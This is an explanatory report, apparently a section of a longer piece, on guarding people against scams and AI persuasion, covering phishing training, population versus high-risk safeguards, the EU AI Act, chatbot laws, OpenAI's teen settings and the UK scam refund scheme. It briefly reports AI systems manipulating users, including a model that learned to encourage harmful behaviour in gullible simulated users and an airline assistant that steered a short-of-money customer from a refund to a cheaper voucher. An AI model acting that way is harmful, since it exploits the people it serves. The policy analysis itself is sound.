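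The effects of training probably fade within months. Ho and colleagues review studies in which gains on security quizzes had disappeared after four or five months, and one in which they lasted only about a month. The medical centre's staff also had to complete a general security course every year, and those who had taken it recently were no less likely to click than those who had taken it long ago. Because the quiz gains faded, it is more likely that the course had no effect on clicking than that it had a lasting one.

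Researchers know even less about how long a warning's effect lasts. Orchinik and Rand measured opinions straight after the conversation, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that people may get used to a disclosure they see repeatedly. Participants in these trials were also paid to read what they were shown. In the British experiment, people had to stay on the page with the notice for at least ten seconds. Most of the San Diego staff spent less time than that on their training.

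## Protecting everyone or protecting groups at risk

An employer that trains only the staff who click on a simulated phishing email gives extra protection to people it expects to be easier to fool. Banks, AI companies and lawmakers can also protect specific groups, for example with special chatbot settings for teenagers, or they can apply one safeguard to everyone. The better choice depends on how much more at risk the protected group is, how large it is, and how much the safeguard burdens people who don't need it.

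### Where most victims come from

In *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose contrasted two ways of preventing disease. A high-risk strategy finds and treats the people most likely to fall ill, while a population strategy lowers everyone's risk a little. Lowering everyone's blood pressure slightly can prevent more deaths than treating only people with high blood pressure, because many more people are at moderate risk.

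The same arithmetic applies to scams. Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers, and a tenth of them are twice as likely as the rest to fall for a scam in a given year.

| | High-risk group | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Yearly risk | 6% | 3% | 3.3% |
| Victims | 600 | 2,700 | 3,300 |
| Share of victims | 18% | 82% | 100% |

Even a perfect safeguard for the high-risk group would leave 2,700 victims. A safeguard for everyone would prevent as many cases if it worked just 18% of the time. The high-risk tenth would make up half the victims only if its members were nine times as likely to be fooled as other people. Few of the gaps described earlier are nearly that large. For example, university employees who had clicked on one simulated phishing email were about twice as likely as their colleagues to click on the next.

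Population strategies may do little for each individual, as John points out in *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*. A safeguard that prevented a third of cases would lower the ordinary customer's risk from 3% to 2%. In any one year, 99 out of 100 ordinary customers would put up with it and gain nothing, so many might want to switch it off.

Rose also warned that when everyone has the same exposure to a cause of disease, comparing the sick with the healthy will reveal only markers of susceptibility and not the cause. If a whole country used the same persuasive chatbot, a study of who changed their minds might identify age or trust as important but miss the chatbot's influence. The choice of model can matter a great deal, as the gap between two versions of GPT-4o in the large UK persuasion study showed.

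### When extra protection is worth more

Counting victims doesn't show how much each one lost. Older Americans who complained to the FBI had lost about 2.4 times as much on average as other complainants. If the high-risk group in the example lost 2.4 times as much per victim, it would account for 35% of the money lost. If it lost ten times as much, it would account for 69%. Some people are also less able to recover, since an 85-year-old usually can't earn back any of the money a fraudster took, while a 45-year-old can earn back some of it.

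Each person a safeguard covers also adds to staff time, delayed payments and irritation. Suppose a safeguard prevents a third of cases and costs £15 per customer.

| | High-risk group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | £150,000 | £1,350,000 |
| Victims prevented | 200 | 900 |
| Cost per victim prevented | £750 | £1,500 |

If each victim would have lost £1,000, the safeguard is worth having only for the high-risk group. At £5 per customer, the cost per victim prevented falls to £250 and £500, both below the loss, so the bank should cover everyone. Cheap safeguards are therefore worth giving to everyone, while expensive ones should be kept for the people at greatest risk, provided the bank can identify them, which also costs money.

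### Whom the law protects

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains both kinds of protection. Article 5 bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban covers systems that have either the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company therefore can't escape the ban by showing that it meant no harm.

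Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* describes the European Commission's February 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* as non-binding. The guidelines' examples of prohibited exploitation include a system that targets older people with scams and an algorithm that advertises predatory financial products to people in poor neighbourhoods who are desperate for money. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count as a specific economic situation. Loneliness doesn't, because anyone can experience it, but exploiting it may fall under a separate ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques. That ban is harder to apply because the technique must also appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision.

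These categories don't match the traits that predict susceptibility in experiments. They don't include trust in AI or gullibility, so the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities might not cover the model that learned to encourage harmful behaviour in gullible simulated users. The airline assistant that steered a customer who was short of money from a $420 refund to a $150 voucher is a closer fit, but a court might not consider a $270 loss a significant harm.

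The EU's older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive is broader in one respect, because it lists credulity, alongside age and infirmity, among the possible reasons for vulnerability. The directive's usual test of a sales practice is its likely effect on an average consumer, someone "reasonably well informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". If the practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of an identifiable vulnerable group, and the trader could have foreseen this, the test becomes its likely effect on the average member of that group.

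Nobody yet knows how strictly authorities will apply the AI Act's ban. It took effect in February 2025 and became enforceable that August. About a year after it took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reported that no authority had announced any enforcement. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since extended Article 5 to systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It also weakened a more general protection. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it, but now they have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

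The Act's disclosure rules protect everyone. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* sets out the duties that have applied since 2 August 2026:

- Companies that provide chatbots must make sure people know from the start that they are talking with an AI, unless this is obvious.
- Businesses and other organisations must label deepfakes, as well as AI-written text on matters of public interest that nobody has properly reviewed.
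- Companies whose systems generate content must mark it in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

The rules leave gaps where people are easiest to fool. Companies don't have to tell users they are dealing with an AI if that would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, so less informed or observant users may get no notice. The European Commission wants companies to interpret this exception narrowly. People who make deepfakes for purely personal purposes don't have to label them, and fraudsters won't label theirs. The notice also doesn't have to include the AI's goal, which was the information that reduced persuasion in the British experiment.

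American states have tried both approaches with companion chatbots. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a reminder at least every three hours that the companion isn't human, whatever the user's age. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires a notice for anyone who might reasonably mistake the chatbot for a person. It requires reminders every three hours only for users the company knows are minors, and a company that doesn't ask about age may know of very few.

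### What AI companies do

OpenAI uses a model to estimate whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18, based on how long the account has existed, the times of day the person is active, their usage patterns and the age they gave (*Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). If the company isn't confident about someone's age, ChatGPT applies the safer settings. Adults whom the model mistakes for minors can restore full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking company.

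OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes settings for users under 18. With these users, the chatbot is meant to avoid romantic talk, claims to have feelings of its own and anything that would make a teenager rely on it emotionally. It also reminds them to take breaks and regularly identifies itself as an AI. These rules make sense given the Claude study, which found a strong association between emotional attachment to the AI and signs that a user had been misled. The announcement lists no protection against political persuasion or scams, and OpenAI describes no equivalent settings for older adults.

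Age prediction will misclassify some people, and TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) cautions that the new protections are no guarantee. Suppose a tenth of users are under 18, and the model correctly identifies 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of adults. Of every 1,000 users, 90 teenagers and 45 adults would get the teenage version, and ten teenagers would get the adult version. A third of the people using the teenage version would therefore be adults. Applying the safer settings in doubtful cases protects more teenagers but restricts more adults.

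Other company rules protect users of all ages. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid people to use its products for impersonation, scams or exploiting others' vulnerabilities. How well such rules work depends partly on whether the model refuses forbidden requests. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) asked models to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request. A refusal protects everyone the model might have persuaded, but a propagandist can switch to a model that doesn't refuse.

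The marks that EU law requires may also help platforms more than readers. According to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026), Anthropic says readers won't be able to tell watermarked text from other text, but it plans to offer a tool to detect the watermark. A social network or email provider could then use the tool to check messages for all its users, including those who wouldn't think to check. A fraudster could still avoid detection by using a model that adds no watermark.

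Companies have tested manipulation mainly on broad samples of the public. Google DeepMind (2026) ran nine manipulation studies in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, averaging about 1,100 people each. In the worked example at the start, it took about 8,700 people to detect whether a tenth of the sample responded differently, so studies of 1,100 could easily miss a greater danger to people over 75. OpenAI has begun publishing evaluations for under-18s on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. These usefully test whether the model's replies meet the company's standards for teenagers, but they can't show how teenagers respond.

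### Refunds, delays and calls from the bank

Since October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to refund eligible customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The rules apply to customers generally but give vulnerable ones extra protection. Firms may refuse customers who took too little care and may deduct up to £100 from a refund, but they can do neither if a customer's vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves.

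Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned, found that the monthly value of APP scams was about 21% lower in the first year than in 2023, a fall equivalent to £73 million a year. Refunds rose from 54% to 65% of all losses. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports a refund rate of 88% for the 18 months to March 2026 because it excludes claims outside the scheme, such as payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

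The scheme covered every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Fraud fell most at the firms where it had been worst, and Frontier Economics argues from this that the scheme helped cause the fall. This is reasonable evidence, but firms with an unusually bad 2023 would probably have improved somewhat anyway. UK Finance, which represents the banks, objects that the evaluation undercounts romance and investment scams, which victims may take months or years to recognise. The evaluation acknowledges that it can't assess these longer scams. None of the figures separate scams that used AI from those that didn't.

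Fraudsters also seem to have moved to payments that the scheme doesn't cover. Losses to scams involving international payments rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics estimates that if the scheme caused all of that increase, and also reduced the scams nobody has reported yet, its net effect would be between a cost of £4 million and a benefit of £8 million a year. The firm thinks the true figure is probably positive, since fraud would otherwise have grown. Protecting only one group could similarly lead fraudsters to target people without that protection.

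UK banks may also delay a payment by up to four business days to investigate if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, according to the FCA, Britain's financial regulator. The FCA's *Authorised Push Payment Fraud* (2024) notes that banks don't have to delay these payments. EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* quotes the minister responsible, who said the purpose was to give banks time to contact victims and "break the fraudster's spell".

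Calling back is a particularly good defence against cloned voices. A woman who hangs up and rings her grandson on his usual number doesn't need to be able to tell his voice from a clone. Calling back works less well against a fraudster who has spent weeks winning someone's trust and has told them what to say if the bank calls.

Banks do get several chances to convince such victims, though. UK Finance says romance scam victims make 9.7 payments on average before they realise what is happening. If each call had an independent 10% chance of convincing the victim, ten calls would convince about 65% of them. The real figure would be lower, because someone who dismisses the first call will probably dismiss the next. Much of the money may also have gone by the time of the later calls. The 21% fall reflects everything banks did, so we can't tell from it how much delays or calls contributed.

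### Objections to singling people out

A system that identifies who needs protection also produces information a manipulator would want. If a fraudster stole the bank's list of 10,000 high-risk customers, each attempt to defraud someone on it would be 1.8 times as likely to succeed as an attempt on a random customer. The list would be most valuable to fraudsters whose attempts are expensive. A company could also misuse its own list, for example by showing its most trusting users more advertising.

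Companies can reduce this danger by judging the payment or the conversation instead of the person. A bank can hold a large first payment to a new account without estimating whether the customer is gullible, and a chatbot can avoid exploiting money troubles without keeping a record of who has them. But a bank that ignores a customer's history will miss some warning signs. Customers could also ask for extra checks, though people who overestimate their ability to spot scams are unlikely to do so.

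Age limits are simple, but they treat capable people as incapable. A 75-year-old who used to run a fraud department might reasonably resent a rule that delayed her payments because of her age. The objection is weaker for teenagers, who will outgrow the restriction and already live with many other age limits.

The UK scheme avoids age limits by asking firms to assess each victim's circumstances, but the results are inconsistent. Frontier Economics found that firms identified vulnerable customers in 2% to 38% of claims. Some of that range may reflect different customers, but it is wide enough to suggest that the same person might qualify as vulnerable at one bank and not at another, which an age limit would prevent.

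One objection to safeguards for everyone is that people stop noticing them. This is a serious problem for notices and training pages, such as the phishing lessons that some hospital staff closed within ten seconds. It matters less for measures that work without the customer's attention. Only 24% of UK consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the scam refund scheme, but it still gave banks a reason to stop scams. Low awareness also makes it less likely that the scheme has made people careless, and Frontier Economics found no evidence that changes in customers' behaviour had affected the level of reported fraud.
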